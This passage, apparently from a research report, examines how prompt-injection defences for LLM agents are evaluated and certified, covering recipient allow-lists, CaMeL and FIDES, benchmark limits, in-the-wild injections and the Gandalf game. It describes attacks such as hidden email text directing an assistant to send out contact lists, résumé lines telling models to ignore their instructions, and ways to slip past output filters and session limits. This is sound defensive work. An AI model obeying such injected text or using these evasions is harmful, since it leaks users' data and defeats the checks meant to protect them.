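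The curve also changes with the attack. PAIR, which uses a language model to reword the request persuasively, is less sensitive to altered characters than GCG, so its success rate falls more slowly and levels off higher. Kumarappan and Mehrotra say that developers need to refit the curve for each model and attack, and they exclude attackers who adapt to the altered copies. Their formula is valid for every $(k,\varepsilon)$-unstable suffix, but developers can only infer from known attacks that the next one will be unstable. Injections in plain English would probably behave more like PAIR's prompts, because "forward the contact list" is still readable after a tenth of its letters are changed.

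### Forbidding an action whatever the email says

Suppose a user tells the email assistant to summarise the morning's messages and send the summary to Priya. Before the assistant reads the messages, a program outside the model looks up Priya in the user's address book and puts her address in a set $A$. One of the messages contains hidden text telling the assistant to send the contact list to an outside address.

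Let $x$ be the whole content of the inbox and $r(x)$ the recipient that the model proposes after reading it. The program passes the email to the mail server only if $r(x)$ is in $A$. If the injection fools the model completely, $r(x)$ is the attacker's address, which isn't in $A$, so the program refuses to send the email. Therefore

$$\text{for every } x,\ \text{the assistant sends email only to addresses in } A.$$

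This proof does not depend on an attack set or on any assumption about how the model behaves. It holds even if the attacker reads the program's source code and makes 800 attempts.

The proof does need the program to check every route by which the assistant can send something. A calendar invitation also emails its guests, so a program that checks only the "send" button would miss those emails. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) compares such programs to the reference monitor, a computer security idea from 1972, which has to check every access, resist tampering and be small enough to verify. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) also traces these defences to the "confused deputy" problem, in which someone tricks a program into misusing authority it holds for another purpose.

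The guarantee covers only the choice of recipient. The hidden text can still make the assistant put a false figure in Priya's summary or send her the whole contact list.

### CaMeL and FIDES

A fixed list of recipients is too rigid for many requests. Suppose the user says, "Send the March invoice to the address in Omar's latest email." The assistant has to take the address from text that an attacker may have written.

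CaMeL, a 2025 system, uses two language models. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, a privileged model sees only the user's request and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python: find Omar's email, extract an address, send the invoice there. A quarantined model reads the email and returns the address, but it can't call tools or send instructions to the privileged model. An injection in the email therefore can't add a step to the plan, but it can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address.

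CaMeL attaches two labels to each value, recording where it came from and who may read it. Before a tool call runs, an ordinary program checks these labels against a policy. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes a policy that allows a call to send data only if every recipient may read it. If only the user and Omar, at his known address, may read the invoice, the program blocks the email that would send it to the attacker.

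FIDES also labels data and checks the labels before a tool call, and it hides selected untrusted content from the planning model. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), which introduced FIDES, reports that it can complete a wide range of AgentDojo tasks with a modest loss of usefulness.

A fixed plan that contains a choice still leaves the attacker some influence. If the plan is to add an event to the calendar when an email is a meeting request and otherwise do nothing, whoever writes the email decides which happens. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several agents, calls this "branch steering" and permits it. It guarantees that the attacker can't take execution outside the plan.

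*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) compares what has been proved about CaMeL and FIDES. FIDES has a noninterference theorem for one particular agent loop, which guarantees, roughly, that protected outputs do not depend on inputs that should not influence them. CaMeL has no comparable theorem, and the paper describes two ways CaMeL's tracking can leak a secret.

One leak in CaMeL can occur when a program skips a step. Suppose a program starts with a public note that describes a customer as rich, and a later step changes the note unless the customer's bank balance is high. If the balance is high, the program skips that step and CaMeL leaves the note labelled public, although the unchanged note now reveals that the balance is high. The program can then email the note to anyone. The other leak comes from a loop outside the tracked code that retries after a failure. Whether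 an attempt fails can reveal one bit of a secret, and enough retries can reveal all of it.

### What the labels and policies miss

A check based on labels can allow an attack if the labels are wrong. These systems normally trust whatever the user types, including text pasted from elsewhere. If someone copies a paragraph from a poisoned web page into their request, CaMeL's privileged model will treat the injection as part of the user's instructions. In the deployed form of FIDES, data with a missing label counts as trusted, according to Narisetty and colleagues, so a developer who forgets a label can also let an attack through.

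Someone also has to write a policy that suits the task. Narisetty and colleagues think the hardest open problem is handling tasks in which untrusted text is supposed to cause an action, such as adding a meeting to the calendar when an email asks for one. A strict policy would block these tasks. The usual alternative is to ask the user for approval, but the attacker can try to deceive the user too, and people who see many approval requests tend to stop reading them.

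Finally, controlling actions doesn't protect what the assistant writes. A poisoned document can lead to a false summary without any forbidden tool call, and CaMeL explicitly leaves such harms out of scope. For example, an injection could change the bank details in an invoice summary that the user has asked the assistant to send to the accountant. The accountant may then pay a thief, even though every action the assistant took was permitted.

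### Proofs and benchmark scores

Narisetty and colleagues classify seven systems of this kind. The table gives part of their comparison, which relies on the systems' own descriptions.

| System | What it enforces | Is the check itself a fixed program? | Does it control who can receive data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual LLM | Separation between two models | Yes | Partly |
| CaMeL | Labels on values and a fixed plan | Yes | Yes |
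| FIDES | Labels for trust and secrecy | Yes | Yes |
| Progent | Rules for each tool call | Yes, but a model writes the rules | Partly |
| Conseca | A policy made for the task from trusted context | Yes | Partly |
| RTBAS | Labels on data | Partly, with a model as screener | Yes |
| FORGE | Written rules for each action | Yes | Partly |

They warn that the published security results for these systems come mostly from static benchmarks, the kind of test on which many detectors looked strong before attackers adapted. They say in the abstract that the systems were validated only on static benchmarks, which is slightly too strong, because they mention in the paper that Progent's developers tried some adaptive attacks.

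The proof about Priya's address holds against both static and adaptive attacks, so the warning doesn't affect it. The warning applies to figures such as Progent's attack success rate of 1.0 per cent on AgentDojo, which describe a whole system on a fixed set of cases. That system includes a model that can change the rules after reading tool results, so the set of approved recipients in the email example would be $A(x)$ instead of $A$. The check still proves that every recipient is in $A(x)$, but this gives little protection if the attacker can write an email that adds their own address to the set.

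Narisetty and colleagues tried to exploit this in Progent with an injection that presented the malicious action as a routine, pre-approved step. On the AgentDojo tasks they used, the standard attack succeeded 25.8 per cent of the time without Progent and 4.2 per cent with it, while their adaptive attack succeeded 2.6 per cent of the time. This is weak evidence that Progent resists adaptation, because they tried only one adaptive attack on a small model, and they suspect that its softer wording also made the agent less likely to obey. The test also provides no evidence about email, because no attack on the office tasks, which include email, succeeded even without a defence. Progent reduced task completion from 45 to 27 per cent. The researchers work for a company that develops agent security tools, and the paper has not been peer reviewed.

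Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language for agents that tracks labels through every step, and proved a noninterference theorem for all programs written in it. A proof assistant checked the theorem, which covers the same interpreter that runs the agent. They then tested an agent written in the language on AgentDojo's banking tasks, where attacks succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs.

The theorem guarantees that information flows only where the labels and any explicit exceptions allow. AgentDojo records whether the attacker's goal was achieved, which can happen through a permitted flow, so the two successful attacks don't refute the theorem. The 0.15 per cent success rate is also little evidence of how often an attacker who studies the agent would succeed, because the rate isn't part of the theorem, and the test doesn't establish it for other attacks.

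Strict checks can also make an agent less useful. With one model, CaMeL completed 77 per cent of AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended agent. On the banking tasks, however, Garby and colleagues found that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved its usefulness. Their own agent completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with the checks off.

### Zero leaks in 15,000 attacks

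Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, report what looks like an ideal result. They put three secrets, including an authentication token, in a model's system prompt and tested nine configurations: no defence, six single defences and two combinations. The attacker was a language model that tried ten prompts per round, kept the most successful and revised them. Five of the single defences eventually allowed a near-complete leak, after between 39 and 277 rounds. The sixth was an output filter, a program that blocks any response containing text from the system prompt. The filter, alone and combined with all the other defences, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. (The paper describes six runs of 5,000 attacks, which would make 30,000, so 15,000 may be the figure for each configuration.)

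The count of zero leaks is less informative than it seems, because the scorer detected leaks in almost the same way that the filter blocks them. The scorer looked for the exact secrets, the assistant's name and runs of at least seven consecutive words from the system prompt. The filter would normally block a response containing any of these before it reached the attacker. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that both the filter and the scorer would miss a response that encoded the token or spelled it out one character at a time.

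The scoring also affected the search. The attacker kept the prompts with the highest leak scores, so a prompt that produced an encoded secret would have scored zero and been dropped before the next round. An adaptive attacker is a weak test of the defence if successful attacks can score zero.

If the 15,000 attacks had been independent, finding no leaks would put the 95 per cent upper bound on the rate of leaks that the scorer can detect at about 0.02 per cent, but each round built on earlier ones. Even a perfect sample could not bound the rate of leaks that the scorer can't detect.

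If its code is correct, the filter guarantees for every input that no response reaching the user contains the blocked text in its original form. This guarantee follows from how the filter works and needs no test attacks, but it doesn't ensure that the token stays secret. Deep and colleagues also recommend keeping secrets out of prompts where possible, which gives a much stronger guarantee because a model can't reveal a token it has never received, in any encoding. Most of the researchers work for a company that sells security testing, and the paper recommends its product by name, but neither argument depends on trusting them.

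### What *The Defense Trilemma* rules out

A developer might hope to get a guarantee for every input by rewriting prompts before the model reads them. Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, prove that one kind of rewriting can't provide it. Let $f(x)$ be a score for how unsafe the model's behaviour is on prompt $x$, and call a prompt safe if its score is below a threshold $\tau$. The defence is a function $D$ that turns each prompt into another prompt. Ideally it would have three properties:

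- *Continuity*: similar prompts have similar rewrites.
- *Utility preservation*: $D(x)=x$ for every safe prompt, so ordinary requests go through unchanged.
- *Completeness*: $f(D(x))<\tau$ for every prompt, so the model's behaviour is always safe.

The main theorem says that no defence can have all three, provided that $f$ is continuous, some prompts are safe and others score above $\tau$, and the space of prompts is connected, meaning that it has no gaps. (It also needs a mild technical condition, that any two different prompts can be separated.)

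To illustrate the proof, suppose prompts are the numbers from 0 to 1, with $f(x)=x$ and $\tau=0.5$. The defence must leave 0.49, 0.499 and every other number below 0.5 unchanged. By continuity, it must leave 0.5 unchanged too. But 0.5 has a score of exactly $\tau$, which isn't below the threshold, so the defence is incomplete.

This failure occurs exactly at the threshold, and it may be harmless if the model politely refuses at that point. Bhatt and colleagues also prove that some prompts stay strictly above the threshold, but only if the score rises fast enough near the threshold compared with how quickly the defence can lower the score.

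The main theorem does not apply to defences that are discontinuous. In the number example, a defence can leave everything below 0.5 alone and replace everything else with 0. An email detector does much the same when it passes one message and blocks another that differs by a single word. Real prompts are also discrete strings of characters. For a finite set of prompts, Bhatt and colleagues prove that a complete defence that preserves utility must turn at least two different prompts into the same one. An email company could easily accept this, because replacing every injected message with "message removed" has that effect.

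The paper's theorems don't affect most defences, despite its subtitle about why "defense wrappers fail". Bhatt and colleagues say that the theorems don't rule out safety through training, changes to the model's architecture, blocklists, output filters or human review. Nor do they rule out the check on Priya's address, which doesn't change the prompt and blocks emails to anyone else.

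## When is the assumption reasonable, and how should results under it be reported?

An approved list of recipients can stop an email assistant from writing to strangers, but it doesn't help an employer whose language model rates job applicants, because the harm there is an undeserved rating. The employer has to rely on how often the model resists injections or a detector catches them, and the closed-world threat model may be close to accurate for this use.

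### Copied lines in résumés

*Understanding and Defending Against Resume-Based Prompt Injections in HR AI* (Akdemir and Levy, 2025) lists 13 injections from real résumés. Eleven of them tell the model to ignore or disregard its instructions, and two are identical. Akdemir and Levy, who both work at the job site Indeed, say that such lines are often popular phrases that circulate online. In every case they identified, the applicant had hidden the text in a very small white font.

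Applicants have little opportunity to adapt, because they usually send one résumé per job, never see the model's rating and can't tell whether a rejection had anything to do with the hidden line. The assumption that attackers don't react to the defence therefore probably holds quite well. The employer can also get a fairly representative set of attacks by checking a random sample of last month's résumés.

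Akdemir and Levy tested their defences on ten injections that Gemini 2.5 had written and they had edited, not on a random sample of real attacks. Several were emotional appeals, such as a claim that the applicant's charity for homeless children would close if they didn't get the job. They tried each injection with five models and 24 combinations of prompts and defences, and some set-ups resisted all ten. Even if the ten had been drawn at random from real attacks, a perfect score would show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that fewer than about 26 per cent of attacks succeed. Testing on more résumés would not lower that figure, because the sample would still contain only ten attacks.

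### Injections on the open web

Injections on web pages also show signs of copying. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) reports the scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that Damianakis and Psounis cite. The scan, together with searches of two databases of internet-connected servers, found about 15,400 injections, and 54 templates accounted for 95 per cent of them. The most common template tells the model to ignore its instructions and return random numbers.

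Many of these injections were attempts by site owners to keep AI systems away. About 4,000 were meant to protect a site's content and 3,000 to identify AI bots, compared with roughly 1,500 meant to manipulate someone's reputation. The injections seldom worked. In 5,200 trials on 13 models, success rates peaked at 8 per cent, for smaller models given the page as plain text. They were between 0.2 and 1.1 per cent when the model was given the page's structure.

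Google scanned the same public web archive and found pranks, attempts to influence search results and a few attempts to steal data. @IT's *Googleが20億のWebを分析 AIを狙う「間接的プロンプトインジェクション」の実態* (2026) reports that Google did not see significant numbers of the advanced attacks that researchers had published in 2025. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) reports that neither Google nor the security company Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

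These results make a test on static attacks look more realistic than the work on adaptive attackers might suggest. But Khodayari and colleagues found their injections by searching for 3,963 known phrases and variants of them, then checking the matches. This method is much better at finding copied wording than original wording, so the 95 per cent figure partly reflects how they searched. Google reports that a wider search produced an overwhelming number of false positives, many of them in articles about prompt injection.

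The mix also seems to be changing. Google's count of malicious injections rose by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026. Forcepoint found one payload on many sites that looked like a test of which AI systems were vulnerable, and whoever planted it may be collecting the kind of feedback that the closed-world model rules out. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, July 2026) reported that the security company Zscaler had found sites with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency.

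### Regression tests, comparisons and workload

Some uses of a fixed attack set don't require $P=Q$ or any other assumption about future attacks. For example, the email company might rerun the same 300 attacks whenever it changes its detector. If the new version misses an attack that the old one blocked, the company has found a fault, wherever the attack came from. However, a perfect score becomes less informative once the company has tuned the detector on those 300 attacks.

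A fixed set is also a fair way to compare two detectors, provided that both block the same share of benign inputs. The developer can ignore the attacks on which the detectors agree. If A alone misses 15 attacks and B alone misses 5, a difference this large would arise by chance about 4 per cent of the time if the detectors were equally good on the source distribution. The comparison is useful to customers as long as B is still better on the attacks they receive, even if the miss rates there are quite different from those on the fixed set. But the ranking can change, as in the *PIArena* results, where DataSentinel did slightly better than PISanitizer on Open-Prompt-Injection and much worse on AgentDojo.

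The assumption is safest when a company wants to predict how many attacks its detector will block next week, perhaps to decide how many people should review them. Most of those attacks are copied, so a rare targeted one hardly affects the total. The company can also compare its prediction with the actual count a week later, which it can't do for missed attacks.

### When a few attacks do most of the harm

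The missed-attack rate counts every missed attack equally, though some can do far more harm than others. The ten payloads in Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* include a request to credit a consultant for a page's content, a command to delete files and full instructions for sending $5,000 through PayPal.

If $n_c$ is the number of attacks of type $c$ in a year, $r_c$ the share that the detector misses and $h_c$ the average harm from a miss, the expected loss is

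$$L=\sum_c n_c\,r_c\,h_c.$$

Suppose the email company's customers receive 10,000 copied attacks and 10 targeted attacks a year. Each copied attack that gets through costs $10, and each targeted attack that gets through costs $50,000. The table compares two hypothetical detectors.

| Detector | Copied attacks missed | Targeted attacks missed | Missed-attack rate | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
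| A | 50 of 10,000 | 5 of 10 | 0.55% | $250,500 |
| B | 200 of 10,000 | 2 of 10 | 2.0% | $102,000 |

B misses almost four times as many attacks as A, but its misses cost the company less than half as much money. The company would choose the wrong detector if it looked only at the average rate. A random sample of 300 attacks probably wouldn't reveal the mistake, because it has only about a 26 per cent chance of containing even one targeted attack.

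The company could try to certify a limit on its average loss in dollars. Conformal risk control allows this if the loss from a single attack has a maximum, here $50,000. But with 999 calibration attacks, the lowest average the company can certify is $50,000/1,000, or $50 per attack, even if none of the 999 causes any loss. That comes to about $500,000 a year, twice A's expected loss.

The example also assumes the company knows how many targeted attacks there are. In practice it knows only about the ones someone noticed. A thief who copies a contact list may leave nothing to report, so the attacks that matter most may be missing from the company's records as well as from its sample.

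### D-SEC: sessions instead of prompts

In *Gandalf the Red*, Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025) propose the Dynamic Security Utility Threat Model (D-SEC), which falls between a fixed attack set and the worst case. They work at Lakera, the company that runs Gandalf, a game in which players try to get a password out of a language model.

D-SEC treats attackers and ordinary users as two separate populations, and its basic unit is a session. An attacker sends a prompt, sees the response and uses it to write the next prompt, until one works or the attacker gives up. For a defence $D$, the attacker failure rate $\mathrm{AFR}(D)$ is the share of attackers who never succeed. The session completion rate $\mathrm{SCR}(D)$ is the share of ordinary users who get through a session without being blocked. With these two measures, the developer chooses the defence that maximises

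$$V(D)=(1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{AFR}(D)+\lambda\,\mathrm{SCR}(D),$$

where $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, is the weight given to ordinary users.

The distribution of attacker sessions depends on the defence $D$, so the model allows attackers to react to it. But to estimate the failure rate, Pfister and colleagues assume that sessions against the same defence are independent draws from one distribution. This amounts to a closed world of sessions, in which attackers may learn within a session but not from each other. If a player posts a winning prompt online, the estimate no longer holds. Pfister and colleagues also treat all successful attacks as equally severe, so D-SEC as they apply it doesn't account for differences in harm.

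To gather data, they ran a randomised version of Gandalf in October and November 2024 and released the results: 279,675 prompts in 36,286 sessions from 15,448 users. They assigned each player at random to one of three OpenAI models and one of three applications: an open-ended chatbot, a chatbot limited to certain topics or a summariser. Players who got past the early levels met three defences in random order:

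- a check for forbidden words
- a second call to the model to judge the conversation
- a stricter system prompt

The final level combined all three.

The combination was much harder to beat than each defence alone. Everyone who reached the final level had already beaten each defence separately, but only 2.9 to 6.4 per cent of them beat the combination, depending on the application. When Pfister and colleagues submitted the last prompt from each session to all three defences, only 14.5 per cent of the prompts were blocked by all three, so the defences tend to catch different attacks.

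Narrower applications also seemed safer. With GPT-4o-mini, players solved an average of 1.5 levels against the open-ended chatbot and 1.0 against the summariser. On the final level, however, players succeeded least often against the open-ended chatbot. This may be because only the better players got that far in the narrower applications.

D-SEC can also represent defences that change during a session. Pfister and colleagues tried a simple one that ends the session after a set number of flagged prompts. They applied it to attacks that none of the separate defences had caught. With the combined defence and a limit of three flags, it would have stopped 75 per cent of them, because the attackers had usually triggered several flags before finding a prompt that worked.

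The players didn't know about this limit when they wrote their prompts. An attacker who knew about it could start a new session after two alarms, or practise on another account. For an email assistant, a session might be all the mail from one address, and addresses are easy to change. If the detector flags 1 per cent of legitimate emails at random, about 8 per cent of innocent people who send 100 emails will also trigger three alarms and lose contact with the user.

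Counting blocked sessions can also understate how much a defence affects ordinary users. Pfister and colleagues found that defensive system prompts made the model's answers shorter and changed their content, even when it didn't refuse the request.

### Recalibration

A company can instead accept that attacks change and keep updating its defence. Gavish (2026) takes this view in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writing that indirect injection is not a problem one solves and moves on from. For the email company, updating the defence would mean collecting new attacks every month, resetting the detector's threshold and computing a new certificate.

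The new certificate covers the mix of attacks when the sample was taken. If 5 per cent of that mix then changes, a certified rate of 1.0 per cent could rise to at most 6.0 per cent under the total variation bound.

More frequent updates reduce this problem but leave less data for each certificate. Suppose the company can identify 10 attacks a day. After 30 days it has 300 and can certify a miss rate of at most 1.0 per cent if the detector misses none, but the oldest attacks are a month old. If it uses only the 60 attacks from the last six days, it can certify at best a limit of about 5 per cent. The new threshold may also prompt attackers to change their emails again.

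Finding the attacks also takes a lot of work. The company has to check a random sample of all incoming mail, because the emails its detector blocked don't include the attacks it missed. If one email in 10,000 contains an injection, someone would have to read about 3 million emails to find 300 injections.

In *OpenEvoShield*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested continual updating over 100 simulated rounds, using a detector that protects a group of language-model agents that exchange messages. Unusually for work on injection, they say that earlier defences rely on a "closed-world assumption", meaning a fixed distribution of attacks and normal behaviour.

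OpenEvoShield measures how far attacks and normal behaviour have each drifted. It adjusts quickly to new attacks but slowly to changes in normal behaviour, so an attacker can't easily pass off an attack as one of those changes. A penalty on changing important parameters keeps it from forgetting old attacks, and a separate test labels unfamiliar attacks "unknown". The table gives attack success rates, in per cent, on one set of prompt injections. New variants arrived every five rounds in the second phase, and new categories in the third.

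| Defence | Rounds 1–30 | Rounds 31–70 | Rounds 71–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.5 | 65.3 | 73.8 |
| INFA-GUARD, never updated | 23.3 | 45.8 | 62.5 |
| INFA-GUARD, simple updates | 22.5 | 29.8 | 40.5 |
| OpenEvoShield | 20.1 | 24.5 | 28.5 |

INFA-GUARD is an earlier detector. Updating clearly helped, and even the simple updates achieved much of the gain. OpenEvoShield also detected 61.8 per cent of attacks in new categories, compared with 19.3 per cent for the simple updates, while blocking under 5 per cent of benign agents.

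The detector learned from the true label of every round, which a real company would have to pay someone to provide. It took five to eight rounds to recover from each new variant, so the next variant usually arrived before the detector had recovered or just as it did. The variants also followed a schedule, and Zhang and colleagues left the study of attackers who respond to the detector's updates for future work.

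They used conformal prediction on data from the first phase to set the threshold for "unknown" attacks. The method's guarantee requires the calibration data and later data to be exchangeable, and they designed the later phases to break that condition. The results after round 30 therefore measure how well the detector performed, but the guarantee doesn't cover them.

### What a closed-world result should state

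The email company could report its test in a short paragraph like this:

> In October 2026 we tested version 4 of our detector on 300 injected emails. Our staff found them by reading a random sample of the mail that customers received in September. We removed near-duplicates and kept one email per sender. The detector missed none, so with 95 per cent confidence it misses at most 1.0 per cent of such attacks, counting each sender once. It blocked 24 of 2,000 ordinary emails (1.2 per cent). The senders did not know which detector we would use, and we tested one attempt from each.

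A customer can use the source and date to judge whether the attacks resemble current ones. The last sentence shows that the figure doesn't apply to an attacker who studies the detector or keeps trying.

The unit of sampling can change the result greatly. Khodayari and colleagues found 12,075 injections in the public web archive, but these came from only 285 hosts (roughly, websites). If a detector blocked all the injections, the upper bound on its missed-attack rate would be about 0.02 per cent if they were independent, but about 1.0 per cent if injections on the same host always succeeded or failed together.

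*GATE AI* (Goehausen and Sousa, May 2026) is a useful test of this list. It is a vendor's evaluation of its own detector, and it discloses more than many academic papers do.

| What to state | What Goehausen and Sousa state |
|---|---|
| Source | 12,111 examples from 16 named public datasets |
| Age of the attacks | Modern models have almost certainly seen some of the datasets in training |
| Duplicates | Near-duplicates kept together only in a side test, not for the main results |
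| Unit of sampling | Single prompts |
| Confidence level | 95 per cent bootstrap intervals |
| Attacks missed | 4.6 per cent overall, 7.3 per cent averaged over datasets |
| Benign inputs blocked | 1.0 per cent overall |
| Attacker | Mostly static, and never one who queries the detector before writing the attack |

The main weakness is the source of the examples. Goehausen and Sousa give an email assistant as a representative use of such detectors, but only 12.6 per cent of their examples come from datasets of indirect injections, while 31.7 per cent are harmful requests and jailbreaks. An email company should therefore pay more attention to the results for individual datasets. Gate missed 3.1 per cent of a sample from LLMail-Inject but ranked seventh of 16 systems on BIPIA.

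The bootstrap intervals come from resampling the test examples with replacement within each dataset. They show how much the results might vary with other prompts from the same 16 datasets in the same proportions. They don't account for the choice of datasets, and they treat related prompts as independent. The method also fails for a perfect score. If a detector misses none of 300 attacks, every new sample will also contain no misses, so the interval runs from 0 to 0 per cent, whereas the Clopper–Pearson upper bound is 1.0 per cent.

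Goehausen and Sousa handle benign inputs well. They use one threshold for all the datasets in their main results, and when they compare Gate with a competitor, they try to match the competitor's published false-alarm rate. They also show that, at a different threshold, Gate would miss only 1.1 per cent of attacks but block 4.2 per cent of benign inputs.

The list should also include the version of the detector. Goehausen and Sousa say that the version they tested may perform differently from the product customers receive, which was trained further on private data. A customer who wanted a bound for that product would have to rerun the test on it.
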